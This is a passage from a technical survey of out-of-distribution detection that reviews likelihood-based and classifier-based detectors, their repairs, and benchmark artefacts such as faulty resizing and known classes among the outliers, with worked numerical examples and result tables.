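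This argument doesn't by itself explain the results on image datasets. Stored pixel values are whole numbers, and an invertible relabelling doesn't change the probability of a discrete image. The PixelCNN that Nalisnick and colleagues used assigns probabilities to discrete images, and it showed the reversal too. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge the difference, but reply that the division into discrete values is itself arbitrary.

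Le Lan and Dinh disagree with Zhang and colleagues mainly about whether the distributions of outliers and training data overlap. If the true density of every outlier is zero, it stays zero under any smooth change of coordinates, so a perfect model would detect the outliers. Le Lan and Dinh instead assume that the density is positive everywhere. They point out that adding even slight Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images would make the distributions overlap, because the noise could in principle turn a picture of a frog into one of a house number.

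That kind of overlap is too small to cause the reversal. If the noise has a standard deviation of one colour level, and a house number differs by 30 levels in every value from the closest possible CIFAR-10 picture, the house number's log density is about $3072\times30^2/2$, or 1.4 million nats, below the peak. This is roughly 2 million bits, far more than the 4,320 bits that SVHN gains from being simple. Estimation error therefore looks like the better explanation for this pair. Le Lan and Dinh's result matters more for anomalies that blend gradually into unusual but legitimate inputs, because even a perfect density may rank such anomalies badly.

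### A mismatch inside SVHN

In *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models*, Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023) found that the official training and test images of SVHN, the dataset at the centre of this debate, don't come from the same distribution. They compared sets of 10,000 images using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets are in the features of an ImageNet classifier. Two separate parts of the training set were 3.3 apart, but the training and test sets were 16.7 apart. For CIFAR-10, both figures were 5.2.

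The SVHN test images seem to be similar to the training images but easier. The difference barely affects classifiers, which probably explains why it went unreported for so long. But a diffusion model and a VAE trained on SVHN both gave the test images higher likelihood than the training images. When Xiao and colleagues shuffled the two sets together and split them again, the difference in distance disappeared and the training images had slightly higher likelihood, as expected.

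Nalisnick and colleagues used the official test images, so some of the 3,300-bit gap may come from this easier selection. The selection can't explain the reversal in general, because the reversal also appears with MNIST. The mismatch may also make likelihood look like a better detector when SVHN is the ID dataset, because SVHN's easy test images get unusually high likelihood, which makes them easier to separate from CIFAR-10.

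## Attempts to repair likelihood-based detection

After researchers found that models trained on CIFAR-10 could assign higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, they looked for ways to correct the score. Most corrections subtract a term from the log-likelihood, such as the part that any smooth image would get, so that the remainder depends more on the training data.

### Disagreement between models

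Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, started from the idea of estimation error. If one model gives house numbers high likelihood by accident, another model trained from a different starting point may not make the same mistake. They trained five models and penalised images on which the models disagreed, using the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC):

$$\text{WAIC}(x)=\mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]-\operatorname{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]$$

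The mean and variance are computed across the five models, and a low score indicates an outlier. With Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, AUROC rose from 7.5% to 100% on SVHN and from 75.6% to 99.7% on CelebA. With VAEs trained on FashionMNIST, it rose from 42.3% to 76.6% on MNIST.

Averaging five Glow models had barely changed the likelihood gap in earlier work, so the variance must close almost all of it. The gap of 3,300 bits between SVHN and CIFAR-10 is about 2,290 nats. If the five models gave identical likelihoods for CIFAR-10, a standard deviation of 48 nats on SVHN, under 1% of an SVHN image's total log-likelihood, would close the gap. Small differences between the models can therefore decide the ranking. The ranking also depends on the units, because the formula subtracts a squared quantity from an unsquared one. In bits per dimension, the same standard deviation gives a variance of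 about 0.0005, against a gap of 1.075.

The result puzzled Choi, Jang and Alemi themselves. When they fitted several Gaussians to samples from a Gaussian, WAIC was highest at the centre, as likelihood is, so WAIC shouldn't detect outliers in a dense region where samples rarely fall. They guessed that SVHN's likelihood is unusually sensitive to a model's starting point and settings.

Nalisnick and colleagues could not replicate the performance reported for WAIC. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) tested WAIC with five PixelCNN++ models on FashionMNIST against MNIST and reported an AUROC of 22.1%, better than the 8.9% of plain likelihood but still far below chance.

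### Likelihood ratios against a background model

Ren and colleagues blamed the background. In FashionMNIST and MNIST, the share of black pixels in an image had a correlation of 0.85 with its log-likelihood, and digits have more black around them than clothes do. Their remedy uses two models of the same design. The first trains on the ordinary data. The second, the background model, trains on copies in which random values have replaced some of the pixels, typically 10% to 20%. The noise should destroy the shapes but leave the general statistics intact. The score is

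$$\text{LLR}(x)=\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)}$$

where $\theta$ is the ordinary model and $\theta_0$ the background model. A low ratio marks an outlier.

For an autoregressive model, the log of the ratio is a sum over pixels. In an invented example, suppose the ordinary model and the background model both give each black background pixel a probability of 0.98. Each of these pixels contributes $\log 1=0$, so their number doesn't affect the sum. If the ordinary model gives a pixel at the edge of a sleeve a probability of 0.30 and the background model gives it 0.10, that pixel contributes $\log 3$, or 1.1 nats. The background cancels only if both models predict it equally well.

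With PixelCNN++, AUROC rose from 8.9% to 99.4% on FashionMNIST against MNIST, and from 9.5% to about 93% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

Ren and colleagues also built a harder test from bacterial DNA. They trained their model on 250-letter fragments from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and used fragments from 60 classes discovered after 2016 as outliers. The share of letters that are G or C, a background statistic, again strongly affected the likelihood. The likelihood ratio raised AUROC from 62.6% to 75.5%. MSP reached 63.4%, an ensemble of 20 classifiers 69.5%, and the Mahalanobis detector only 52.5%, although it had scored 94.2% on FashionMNIST against MNIST. Classes that were genetically further from the training bacteria were easier to detect.

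This is a near shift, and it resembles real use more closely than house numbers do, because new bacteria turn up after a classifier is trained. The improvement is substantial, but with an AUROC of 75.5%, the detector still misranks about one in four pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs.

### Subtracting an image's complexity

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, replaced the background model with an ordinary image compressor. They had averaged random noise into larger and larger blocks, which makes an image steadily simpler, and found that a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave it steadily higher likelihood. Across 12 datasets, the compressed size of an image and its log-likelihood under CIFAR-10 models had correlations of −0.90 or stronger. Their score is

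$$S(x)=-\log_2 p(x)-L(x)$$

with both terms in bits per dimension. $L(x)$ is the size of the image after lossless compression, and a high score marks an outlier. The score is also a likelihood ratio, because any lossless compressor implies a probability model in which an image that compresses to $n$ bits has probability $2^{-n}$.

Take two images with invented numbers. A detailed CIFAR-10 photograph of a frog costs 3.4 bits per dimension under the generative model and 5.0 under the compressor. A plain house number costs 2.3 and 2.9. By likelihood alone, the house number looks more familiar. The scores are

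$$3.4-5.0=-1.6\quad\text{(frog)},\qquad 2.3-2.9=-0.6\quad\text{(house number)}$$

so the house number now looks less familiar. The generative model saves 1.6 bits per dimension on the frog, because it has learned what CIFAR-10 images look like, but only 0.6 on the house number. A detailed photograph of an unfamiliar animal might cost 3.5 and 5.0, however, and its score of −1.5 would barely differ from the frog's.

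The measured results follow this pattern. The table gives AUROC for models trained on CIFAR-10, first with likelihood and then with the corrected score, using the FLIF compressor.

| Outliers | Glow | PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8.3% → 95.0% | 8.3% → 92.9% |
| CelebA | 62.1% → 86.3% | 62.4% → 77.6% |
| TinyImageNet | 66.3% → 71.6% | 64.2% → 58.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2% → 73.6% | 52.6% → 53.5% |
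| CIFAR-10 test images | 56.4% → 61.8% | 50.6% → 51.4% |

The last row matters because Serrà and colleagues compared each outlier set with CIFAR-10's training images. Glow scored even new CIFAR-10 images as somewhat unfamiliar, so some of its 73.6% on CIFAR-100 comes from the difference between training images and new ones. With PixelCNN++, the correction left CIFAR-100 almost indistinguishable from CIFAR-10.

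### Typicality in batches

The two-sided typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues flags a whole batch of $M$ images when

$$\left|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p(x_m)-\hat{\mathbb{H}}\right|>\epsilon$$

where $\hat{\mathbb{H}}$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training images. To set $\epsilon$, they drew many batches from held-out ID images and chose the value that flags about 1% of them.

Batches help because averaging over $M$ images shrinks random variation by a factor of $\sqrt M$. If the outliers' mean log-likelihood is one standard deviation away from the training mean, a batch of 25 is five standard errors away. But averaging doesn't help when the two means are the same. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the typicality test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. An ordinary t-test on the likelihoods did about as well on most natural-image pairs,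 so the benefit comes mainly from testing both tails.

The batch must also come from a single source, but a camera may record one unfamiliar object among hundreds of ordinary scenes. Serrà and colleagues tried a two-sided test on single images, again with Glow trained on CIFAR-10. AUROC was 84.5% on SVHN but 45.8% on CelebA, where plain likelihood had reached 62.1%. A second threshold can worsen detection when the outliers' likelihoods fall in the middle of the normal range.

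### Likelihood regret and ROSE

Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, found that many of the existing repairs failed on VAEs. The part of a VAE that compresses an image (the encoder, with parameters $\phi$) and the part that reconstructs it (the decoder, with parameters $\theta$) together give a lower bound $\mathcal{L}(x;\theta,\phi)$ on the log-likelihood. Likelihood regret measures how much this bound would improve if the encoder could adapt to one image:

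$$R(x)=\max_{\phi'}\mathcal{L}(x;\theta,\phi')-\mathcal{L}(x;\theta,\phi)$$

The trained encoder should already be close to its best on a familiar image, so the regret is small. Further tuning should help more on an outlier, making the regret larger. A simple image gets high values in both terms, so most of its advantage cancels.

The method needs a fresh optimisation for every image and works only with VAEs. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, proposed a faster relative called ROSE. It estimates how far an image would pull the model's parameters if it joined the training set:

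$$S(x)=s(x)^{\top}\mathcal{F}^{-1}s(x),\qquad s(x)=\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)$$

The matrix $\mathcal{F}$ records how large the training images' gradients are along each combination of parameters, so an image with an unusual gradient scores high. ROSE calculates this score for each layer and takes the largest standardised value. It processed about 110 images a second, compared with 2.5 for likelihood regret.

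### The repairs on the same model

Choi, Yoon and colleagues tested the single-image repairs on one VAE trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows AUROC, and the complexity correction uses PNG as its compressor.

| Outliers | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Complexity | Regret | ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8.1% | 5.0% | 91.0% | 95.3% | 90.7% |
| CelebA | 42.8% | 33.3% | 58.8% | 68.2% | 77.8% |
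| LSUN | 59.5% | 59.3% | 66.0% | 51.3% | 52.6% |
| MNIST | 0.0% | 82.5% | 98.5% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Random noise | 100% | 100% | 17.2% | 99.7% | 100% |
| One constant colour | 27.7% | 22.3% | 100% | 99.5% | 97.3% |

The likelihood ratio had reached 93% on SVHN with PixelCNN++, but it did worse than plain likelihood with this VAE and got 47.9% with a Glow model. The complexity correction failed on noise, which plain likelihood detects perfectly. Noise hardly compresses, so subtracting its large compressed size more than cancels the effect of its low likelihood.

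No method exceeded 66% on LSUN's scene photographs, and regret and ROSE, the best two on SVHN and MNIST taken together, were close to chance. LSUN counts as a far shift by content, but its images are natural photographs with much the same range of detail as CIFAR-10's.

Choi, Yoon and colleagues designed ROSE, and for the likelihood ratio they picked the background model that worked best on MNIST, so their comparison may favor ROSE. But it also includes ROSE's failures. With a Glow model trained on FashionMNIST, ROSE reached only 56.2% on MNIST, while the complexity correction reached 92.2%.

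### House numbers in brighter light

The same group then changed the brightness of the outliers and left the CIFAR-10 images alone. Brightening a house number doesn't change what it shows, so a good detector should still flag it. They tested the likelihood ratio with four kinds of background model. They trained one on images with random pixel replacements, as Ren and colleagues had proposed, and the other three on images blurred by Gaussian smoothing, by keeping only the strongest spatial frequencies, or by dropping the weakest components of a matrix decomposition. The table gives AUROC for SVHN against CIFAR-10 on a VAE.

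| Detector | 0.2× brightness | Normal | 1.4× | 1.8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio, Gaussian blur | 99.5% | 94.7% | 63.8% | 31.2% |
| Ratio, frequency blur | 65.3% | 93.8% | 92.7% | 88.6% |
| Ratio, matrix blur | 29.6% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 74.9% |
| Ratio, random pixels | 0.4% | 5.0% | 20.8% | 45.7% |
| ROSE | 80.9% | 90.7% | 93.4% | 96.5% |

The three blurs seem to work equally well at normal brightness, but at 1.8 times that brightness the Gaussian version ranks most house numbers as more familiar than CIFAR-10 images, while the frequency version still works. On CelebA, the Gaussian version fell from 94.1% on very dark faces to 45.8% at normal brightness and 0.4% on very bright faces.

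These results show that a high score on unaltered SVHN is little evidence of why a repair works, since a change in lighting reversed the Gaussian version's ranking. They don't refute the original likelihood ratio, which used PixelCNN++ and no blurring.

### Were the repairs fitted to the known failures?

The researchers who tried to repair likelihood-based detection all knew which dataset pairs a repair had to fix, and most of their papers involved choices that could have favoured those pairs. But unlike Lee and colleagues with the Mahalanobis detector, none of them fitted weights to SVHN images.

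Choi, Jang and Alemi first found that their FashionMNIST VAE did badly on every outlier dataset. They traced the problem to poor reconstructions and retrained the model with a tenth of the usual weight on the term that regulates the codes, after which detection improved. Ren and colleagues tuned their background models on outliers that they didn't use for testing, which is better practice. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, however, the tuning outliers were greyscale copies of CIFAR-10. These copies are simpler than the originals, so tuning on them probably favours settings that correct for simplicity, which detecting SVHN also requires.

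The complexity score has no parameters to fit, but it requires choosing a compressor. With Glow trained on FashionMNIST and MNIST as the outliers, AUROC was 99.7% with FLIF, 84.1% with PNG and 49.3% with JPEG2000. FLIF also produced the smallest files almost every time, which is a reason to prefer it regardless of its result on MNIST. For the typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues, the theory suggests estimating the entropy from samples from the model. They used training images instead, because preliminary tests showed markedly better outlier detection that way.

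None of these choices is improper, and each leaks far less information than a regression fitted to the test outliers. But together they make the results on the two famous image pairs weak evidence about other outliers. The bacterial test is stronger evidence because its tuning and test classes were different and were separated by date of discovery. Its gain was 13 points, compared with 84 and 90 on the image pairs.

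### Local intrinsic dimension

Kamkari and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, look for the correction in the generative model itself. They argue that a region can have very high density but so little volume that it contains almost no probability. The local intrinsic dimension of a point is roughly the number of independent directions in which one can move from it and still find plausible data.

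An invented example in two dimensions shows the effect. A square with sides of length 1 has density 0.999, so it holds 99.9% of the probability. A strip of length 1 and width 0.0001 has density 10, so it holds

$$10\times1\times0.0001=0.001$$

or 0.1%. A point in the strip has ten times the likelihood of a point in the square, yet the model generates such points once in a thousand samples. Inside the square there are two directions to move in, and along the strip there is effectively one.

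Their detector therefore uses two thresholds, flagging an image if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but its local dimension is low. House numbers would fall in the second group, since a smooth image of a digit can vary in fewer ways than a photograph. The method resembles the complexity correction, but the dimension estimate comes from the model, so it needs no external compressor. An outlier whose likelihood and local dimension both match the training data passes both tests, so the method has no obvious advantage on unfamiliar classes photographed in a familiar style.

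### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, each image gets a random amount of noise, and the network predicts the noise that was added. The prediction errors at all noise levels, suitably weighted, give a bound on the image's log-likelihood.

Early diffusion-based detectors mostly ignored likelihood. They added noise to an input, used the model to remove it, and flagged the input if the result differed too much from the original. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) returned to likelihood and found the familiar problem that an image's complexity strongly affects its likelihood, mainly through the terms for low noise levels. The paper therefore uses a complexity-corrected likelihood ratio, and reports results comparable to those of the best detectors based on other generative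 models.

Better image generation hasn't removed the difficulty. Li and colleagues tested the Diffusion Transformer, a model trained on ImageNet that generates detailed images of 256 by 256 pixels. Its diffusion loss, used directly as a score, detected plants and animals from iNaturalist reasonably well but failed badly on pictures of textures. The model often restored noisy texture images accurately, although it had never trained on that dataset. This is also a problem for reconstruction-based detectors, which rely on the model restoring outliers poorly.

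### Whether density answers the question

Li and colleagues have a more basic objection. A user wants to know whether $x$ came from somewhere else, and by Bayes' rule

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{P(\text{ID}\mid x)}=\frac{P(\text{OOD})}{P(\text{ID})}\cdot\frac{p(x\mid\text{OOD})}{p(x\mid\text{ID})}$$

A generative model estimates only the density of in-distribution (ID) data. That density alone can't identify outliers, because an input can be rare in ID data and even rarer among outliers, or common in both.

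In their example, ID data come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, written $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, and outliers come from $\mathcal{N}(2,1)$. The model is $\mathcal{N}(\mu,1)$, with $\mu$ left to choose. Setting $\mu=0$ reproduces the ID distribution exactly. Its likelihood then ranks points by their distance from zero, and with $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian,

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi(\sqrt2)^2+\big(1-\Phi(\sqrt2)\big)^2\approx85.5\%$$

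Moving $\mu$ towards $-\infty$ makes the model fit the data arbitrarily badly. But its likelihood then ranks points by how far left they lie, and AUROC rises to $\Phi(\sqrt2)\approx92.1\%$, the highest possible for any score on this pair.

Li and colleagues found the same tension in trained models. They fitted Gaussians to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, as the Mahalanobis detector does, and then gradually replaced the fitted covariance with one that treats all directions alike. This steadily improved detection of ImageNet-OOD, a set of unseen classes, even though the fit to ID data steadily worsened. Among RealNVP flows of different sizes trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10, those with the worst likelihood were also poor detectors, but beyond a certain point AUROC fell as likelihood improved.

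They don't think typicality escapes the problem, because it too depends on what one chooses to measure. In a standard Gaussian with $d$ dimensions, the origin is very atypical in length but typical in the average of its coordinates. The point with every coordinate equal to 1 has the typical length, but for $d=3072$ its average is 55 standard deviations from the expected value. The level of detail matters too. If a dataset has equal numbers of cats and dogs, but ten breeds of cat and a thousand of dog, a model of breeds makes each dog look a hundred times more unusual than each cat, which doesn't help someone who wants to detect cars.

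The best reply to Li and colleagues is that the likelihood ratio and the complexity correction do estimate the ratio they ask for, with a guess at the outlier density as the numerator. Every detector has to assume something about outliers, since Zhang and colleagues had already shown that no score beats chance against every possible outlier distribution. Plain likelihood is the right score if outliers are spread evenly over all possible pixel values. The likelihood ratio is right if outliers look like noisy training data, and the complexity correction is right if they follow the distribution implied by a general-purpose compressor, in which images that compress to fewer bits are more probable.

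The Gaussian example also supports this reply. The model with $\mu$ near $-\infty$ scores higher only because the outliers lie on the right. If they came from $\mathcal{N}(-2,1)$, its AUROC would be 7.9%, while the accurate model's would still be 85.5%. Someone who doesn't know which side the outliers will come from has good reason to prefer the accurate model.

Using a guess about what outliers look like in the numerator can still help, as the bacterial test suggests. For image models, the guesses so far mostly describe outliers with different low-level statistics. A CIFAR-100 photograph is about as complex as a CIFAR-10 one and has a similar background, so the numerator and denominator change together and the ratio gives little evidence of which dataset the image came from.

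## Detection when the outliers resemble the training images

Low-level statistics can also help detectors built on a classifier. On a far-shift pair such as CIFAR-10 against SVHN or LSUN, the outliers usually differ from the training images in colour, texture and sharpness as well as content, and often in how they were cropped, shrunk or compressed.

Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, tested how well pixel colours alone can identify outliers. They fitted a mixture of three Gaussians to CIFAR-10's pixel values in each colour channel and used its likelihood as the detector score. This model contains no information about shapes or objects.

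They measured average precision instead of AUROC. Images are ranked from most to least suspicious. For each outlier, they calculated the share of outliers among the images up to and including that one, and average precision is the mean of these shares. If the order is outlier, in-distribution, outlier, in-distribution, the shares are 1 and 2/3, so average precision is 83%. Guessing gives roughly the share of outliers in the test, which is 50% when the two groups are the same size.

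On the outlier sets from ODIN's tests, the pixel model's average precision was 99.8% for resized LSUN, 99.2% for iSUN, 99.0% for resized TinyImageNet and 96.8% for cropped TinyImageNet. It was only 58.1% for cropped LSUN, because many of the crops are patches of almost uniform colour, and the model gives these high likelihood, much as it does house numbers. Just measuring edge strength in each image gave about 87.5% on that set.

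Ahmed and Courville then trained the pixel model on nine CIFAR-10 classes and used the tenth as outliers, repeating this with each class as the outlier. Average precision fell to 11.2%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

### Faulty resizing

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) found in *CSI* that the resized images were so easy to detect partly because the versions of LSUN and TinyImageNet that Liang and colleagues released with ODIN contain visible noise from a faulty resizing procedure. Shrinking a photograph properly involves averaging nearby pixels; otherwise, fine detail can turn into speckle and jagged edges.

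To show how much this noise gives away, Tack and colleagues built a detector that only measures smoothness. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixel values and compares the total with the average for the training images:

$$\text{TV}(x)=\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{N}}(x_i-x_j)^2,\qquad s(x)=\Big|\text{TV}(x)-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\text{TV}(x_m)\Big|$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of neighbouring pairs and $x_1,\dots,x_M$ are the training images. A smooth row of pixels with values 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 contributes 0.02 to the total, while a noisy row with values 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3 contributes 0.61. Images much rougher or smoother than usual get a high score, which marks them as outliers.

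Tack and colleagues also made new outlier sets with a standard resizing function. The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data. For LSUN and ImageNet images, it lists the result on the old files first, then on the new ones.

| Detector | LSUN | ImageNet pictures | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | 95.7% → 44.1% | 90.5% → 52.8% | 85.9% | 52.1% |
| MSP, ordinary classifier | 90.7% → 87.5% | 88.3% → 87.4% | 88.6% | 85.8% |
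| Rotation prediction | 89.2% → 77.7% | 90.5% → 83.2% | 97.6% | 79.0% |
| CSI, trained without labels | 97.5% → 90.3% | 97.6% → 93.3% | 99.8% | 89.2% |

The rotation detector uses a network trained to predict an image's rotation angle. All the networks in the table are ResNet-18s.

On the old LSUN files, the smoothness score did slightly better than the 95.4% that Liang and colleagues had reported for MSP with a DenseNet, but it was useless on the new files. The noise also changed the ranking of real detectors. Rotation prediction did better than MSP on the old ImageNet pictures but worse on the new ones.

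Tack and colleagues changed the photographs as well as the resizing when they made the new files. They took the LSUN pictures from that dataset's training images and the ImageNet pictures from a 30-class subset, without four classes that overlap with CIFAR-10. Some of the change in AUROC may therefore come from the content of the pictures.

Their comparison doesn't include ODIN or the Mahalanobis detector, so it is unclear how much of those detectors' gains came from the noise. ODIN also did well on the cropped images, which hadn't gone through the faulty step, so the noise can't explain all of its lead. The Mahalanobis results are more doubtful, since Lee and colleagues used the resized files and early layers often separated those files best.

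### ODIN on held-out CIFAR-100 classes

Liang and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into 80 training classes and 20 outlier classes, which removes most of these cues because all the images are the same size and come from the same collection. The table shows FPR95 for MSP and ODIN, in that order, on networks trained on the 80 classes, with resized LSUN for comparison.

| Network | 20 held-out classes | LSUN, resized |
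|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 84.1% → 81.1% | 84.9% → 45.9% |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 80.4% → 78.3% | 81.9% → 49.0% |
| Wide ResNet, 40 layers | 82.4% → 78.4% | 79.1% → 51.2% |

The held-out classes and the LSUN scenes were about equally hard for MSP to detect. ODIN cut the error on LSUN by a third to a half. On the held-out classes, it barely changed the error, even with settings tuned on images from those classes, and the DenseNet's AUROC rose only from 76.6% to 77.8%.

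Liang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with images of an apple, which is one of the 80 known classes, and a red pepper, which is not. The DenseNet gave the two images similar outputs, with the second and third logits close to the first. The gap between the top logit and the mean, which ODIN relies on at high temperatures, can't separate two images whose logits follow the same pattern.

When a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 was tested with CIFAR-100 as the outliers, ODIN lowered FPR95 from 57.1% to 47.2%, although AUROC rose by less than a point. With the datasets swapped, FPR95 fell only from 81.8% to 81.4%. Liang and colleagues suggest that the CIFAR-10 network did better because it classified its own test images more accurately, at around 95% against 77% for the CIFAR-100 network.

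### Leaving out one class at a time

Ahmed and Courville wanted tests like the CIFAR-100 split to become the standard. They argued that a detector needs a context, such as object recognition, that determines which changes matter. A bed in a kitchen is an anomaly for a system that classifies scenes, but a system that recognises objects should still label the bed correctly. Neither system should flag differences between cameras or compression methods. Their examples of anomalies worth detecting include a new species in a naturalist's photograph and an unfamiliar disease in a medical scan.

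In their main test, they trained one classifier for each class in a dataset, leaving that class out of training and using it as the outliers. They did this for CIFAR-10, STL-10 and five groups of closely related ImageNet classes. For ODIN they fixed $T=1000$ and $\varepsilon=0.00005$, since a user would have no outliers to tune it on. The table shows average precision, which they chose because, unlike AUROC, it reflects how rare the outliers are.

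| ID data | Guessing | MSP | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.0% | 34.9% | 36.6% |
| STL-10 | 10.0% | 21.1% | 22.3% |
| Hounds | 8.3% | 23.9% | 25.9% |
| Cars | 10.0% | 21.5% | 22.5% |
| Snakes | 11.1% | 18.6% | 19.2% |
| Spiders | 16.7% | 21.2% | 24.2% |
| Fungi | 16.7% | 42.6% | 44.6% |

ODIN outperformed MSP on every dataset, but only by 0.6 to 3 points. Both detectors were far better than guessing on CIFAR-10 and fungi, but not on snakes or spiders. These results are averages, and performance varied widely between classes. With MSP on CIFAR-10, average precision was 49.1% when deer were the unknown class but only 14.1% when automobiles were, probably because the classifier had learned to recognize trucks.

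Training the classifier to predict rotations as well as classes raised MSP's average precision on CIFAR-10 from 34.9% to 40.2% and raised classification accuracy from 96.0% to 96.8%. Higher accuracy alone was not enough to improve detection, however. When Ahmed and Courville instead masked part of each training image, accuracy rose to 96.3% but average precision fell slightly, to 34.4%.

Tests with held-out classes can still contain shortcuts. Ringneck snakes are small, so photographers often show them in someone's hand, and pictures of race cars usually include a track. A detector could flag the hand or the track without responding to the animal or vehicle. Ahmed and Courville recommended holding out each class in turn so that no single shortcut influences the result too much.

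### The relative Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis detector can do worse than MSP when the outliers resemble the training images. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as outliers. The Mahalanobis distance on the final features had an AUROC of 74.9%, compared with 80.1% for MSP.

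They split the distance into directions ordered from the most variation to the least, as Kamoi and Kobayashi had done. The outliers were clearly farther away than ID images in the first 120 directions, but about equally far in the rest. The total distance sums the contributions from every direction, so random variation in the uninformative ones obscures the difference in the first 120.

By contrast, the low-variance directions were the most useful for telling CIFAR-10 from SVHN. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs apparently vary in those directions in much the same way. A single Gaussian fitted to all the classes together worked well on SVHN, but it gave Ren and colleagues an AUROC of only 52.9% with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

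Their relative Mahalanobis distance puts that single Gaussian to a different use. Write $\text{MD}_c(x)$ for the squared Mahalanobis distance to the mean of class $c$, using the shared covariance $\Sigma$. The second distance ignores the classes and uses the mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$ of all the training features:

$$\text{MD}_0(x)=\big(\phi(x)-\mu_0\big)^{\top}\Sigma_0^{-1}\big(\phi(x)-\mu_0\big)$$

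The new score subtracts the distance to the nearest class from this background distance:

$$S(x)=\max_c\big[\text{MD}_0(x)-\text{MD}_c(x)\big]$$

A low score marks an outlier. Half of the difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the class density to the background density, up to a constant. This is the same idea as the likelihood ratio for generative models, but it uses a classifier's features and needs no second network.

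Ren and colleagues illustrate the effect with simulated data. Each point has 1,024 features, all with a standard deviation of 0.25 around their means. The two ID classes have means of −1 and 1 in the first feature, and the outliers have means of −3 and 3. The other 1,023 features have a mean of zero for every group.

An outlier at 3 is eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean, which adds 64 to its squared distance. But the other features add about 1,023 to every point's squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 45, so many in-distribution points have larger distances than many outliers. In the simulation, AUROC was 83.1%.

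Subtracting the background distance almost completely cancels the contribution of those 1,023 features, because their means and variances are nearly the same with or without the class labels. In the first feature, the background variance is $1+0.25^2=1.0625$. For an ID point at 1 and an outlier at 3, the scores are therefore about

$$\frac{1^2}{1.0625}-0\approx0.9,\qquad \frac{3^2}{1.0625}-64\approx-55.5$$

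The two groups no longer overlap, and AUROC rises to 100%.

The improvement on real data was smaller. The table gives AUROC, and its last row uses the bacterial DNA test.

| ID data | Outliers | MSP | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 80.1% | 74.9% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.3% | 88.5% | 89.7% |
| Older bacterial classes | Newer bacterial classes | 66.5% | 53.1% | 69.0% |

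The change repaired the Mahalanobis detector, but the detector then beat MSP by only 0.4 to 2.5 points. It does have the advantage of no settings to tune. Keeping only the directions with the most variation also helped on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, but the best result was 79.7%, and choosing the right number of directions required using the outliers.

The relative distance was also more stable during training. On the DNA data, the original detector's AUROC fell from 66.2% to 53.1% as the classifier became more accurate, while the relative version improved. When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned large pretrained networks, the relative version's advantage often shrank or reversed. The relative version probably also detects far shifts somewhat less well, because the subtraction removes part of the signal that made house numbers easy to detect.

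The original distance is still weak at detecting outliers that resemble the training images. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) found the same weakness with a ResNet-18, and reports that adjusting the covariance improves both the original distance and the relative version.

### Known classes among the outliers

Some benchmarks penalised detectors for accepting images of classes in their training data. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) found in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* that about 15% of TinyImageNet's test images show CIFAR-10 classes. These images include three kinds of cat and six breeds of dog, such as golden retrievers and Chihuahuas. With TinyImageNet as the outlier set, a detector can get a perfect score only if it accepts a dog from CIFAR-10 and flags a similar dog from TinyImageNet.

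Yang and colleagues relabeled the matching classes as ID and searched the remaining classes by hand for pictures containing a known object. They then tested detectors on DenseNets that earlier researchers had released. MCD, the third detector in the table, uses two classifiers trained to disagree on auxiliary outliers. Each cell gives the result with the old labels, then with the new ones.

| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
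|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 0.5% → 55.0% | 99.8% → 88.8% |
| Energy | 1.6% → 50.6% | 99.5% → 90.4% |
| MCD | 0.01% → 68.6% | 99.9% → 88.9% |

An example shows how relabelling 15% of the outliers can have such a large effect. Suppose a detector perfectly separates the two datasets but responds to nothing else. If each has 10,000 test images, the ID set after relabelling contains 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,500 TinyImageNet images. To accept 95% of these 11,500, the detector can reject only 575, so it has to accept 925 of the 1,500 relabelled images. It can't distinguish them from the other TinyImageNet images, so it also accepts about 62% of the remaining outliers.

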